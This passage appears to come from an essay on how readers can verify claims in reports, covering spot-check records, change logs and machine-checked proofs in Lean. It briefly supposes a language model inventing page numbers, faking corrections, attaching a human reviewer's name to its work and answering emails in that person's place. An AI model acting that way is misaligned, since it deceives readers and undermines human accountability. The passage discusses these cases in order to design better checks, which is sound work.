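A reader can test one line of this record without repeating the whole review. To check the revenue claim, the reader opens the accounts at page 31, finds the two amounts and divides one by the other, which takes about two minutes. To check the renewals, the reader runs the saved search again. A label or a signature gives the reader nothing similar to test. Links in court filings let a judge confirm that a case exists, but this record also includes the passage or number meant to support the claim.

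Spot-checks are good at exposing a record that is false throughout but poor at finding a single false line. Suppose a record has 30 lines and the reader tests three at random. If all 30 are invented, the first test will almost certainly reveal it. If six are false, the reader has about a 50% chance of hitting at least one, and if only one is false, the chance is 10%. The reader should pick claims from the report and look for them in the record, because someone who picks lines from the record won't notice if the most doubtful claim is missing from it. Neither method will show what the report should have discussed but didn't, like the missing adoption plan in Atlassian's proposal.

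The column of changes looks like the best evidence of a human at work, but its value depends on how many errors the draft contains. If one claim in ten is wrong in a typical draft, a careful reviewer of 30 claims would find nothing to change only 4% of the time, so a record with no changes should worry the reader. If one claim in 50 is wrong, a careful reviewer would find nothing to change 55% of the time. As drafts improve, an honest record will list fewer changes.

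A language model can write such a record in seconds. If it doesn't open the sources, it will invent page numbers and amounts, and a reader who turns to page 31 will find something else there. Submitting an invented record is therefore risky if readers sometimes check. Someone could also easily claim to have corrected a mistake that was never in the draft. A writing history helps test that claim, because a version saved before the review should contain the wrong figure.

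The harder case is a model that opens the sources. It can find page 31, copy the right amounts, correct the draft and enter Priya's name and a date. Every spot-check will then succeed, which is good evidence that the claims match their sources but no evidence that Priya was involved. Her name is only an attestation, like Stephan's on the mortgage affidavits. Someone could ask her which competitor was cheaper, but she might not remember even if she did the work, and a model can answer for her if the reply comes by email.

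Whether this matters depends on the line. Nobody needs Priya's judgment to divide £50.1 million by £48.1 million. But a person who knows the market might object that the cheapest of the three competitors sells a different product, so the comparison is misleading even though the prices are correct. A company could let a model check the arithmetic, record the model as the checker, and reserve human names for lines that need judgment. The named people would then have fewer lines to check and better reasons to remember them.

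A reviewer who has already opened a source might need another minute to record the check, which would add two hours for a report with 120 claims. No one appears to have published a trial of whether such records lead people to check more, or whether readers look at them.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, readers don't need a human to check the steps. The author writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, rejects the proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The part of the checker that has to be right is small, and thousands of people rely on it, so mistakes in it are rare. LLVM's policy encourages proofs from Alive2, which serve a similar purpose for changes to a compiler.

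Unlike most of the other signs, a machine-checked proof is equally good evidence when a model writes it, because the proof checker rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks. Anyone can rerun the checker, and it works just as well when everyone knows about it. Readers still have to check that the proof is complete, because Lean lets authors mark a step as unfinished with the word "sorry" or add their own assumptions. Lean can help by listing every assumption the proof depends on.

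A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof of it. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A statement can also include a condition that nothing satisfies. Any claim about every even prime number greater than 2 is true, because there are no such numbers.

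A person therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which may fill one page when the proof fills hundreds. Reading alone is a weak test, because a statement with a missing condition looks as tidy as a complete one. Trying examples is a better test. For the sorting program, the reviewer could check whether the statement excludes an obviously wrong program, such as the one that returns an empty list. For the theorem about primes, the reviewer could check whether any number meets the conditions. A model can suggest such examples, but someone who knows what the author wanted has to decide which should fail.

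Few claims in ordinary reports could be checked this way. A proof checker can confirm that a growth rate follows from two revenue figures, but not that the company earned the money. Even where a proof is possible, the file looks the same whether or not anyone has checked that the statement means what it was intended to mean. Along with the proof, the author could publish the examples of wrong programs that the statement excludes, so that a reader can try to think of one it fails to exclude.
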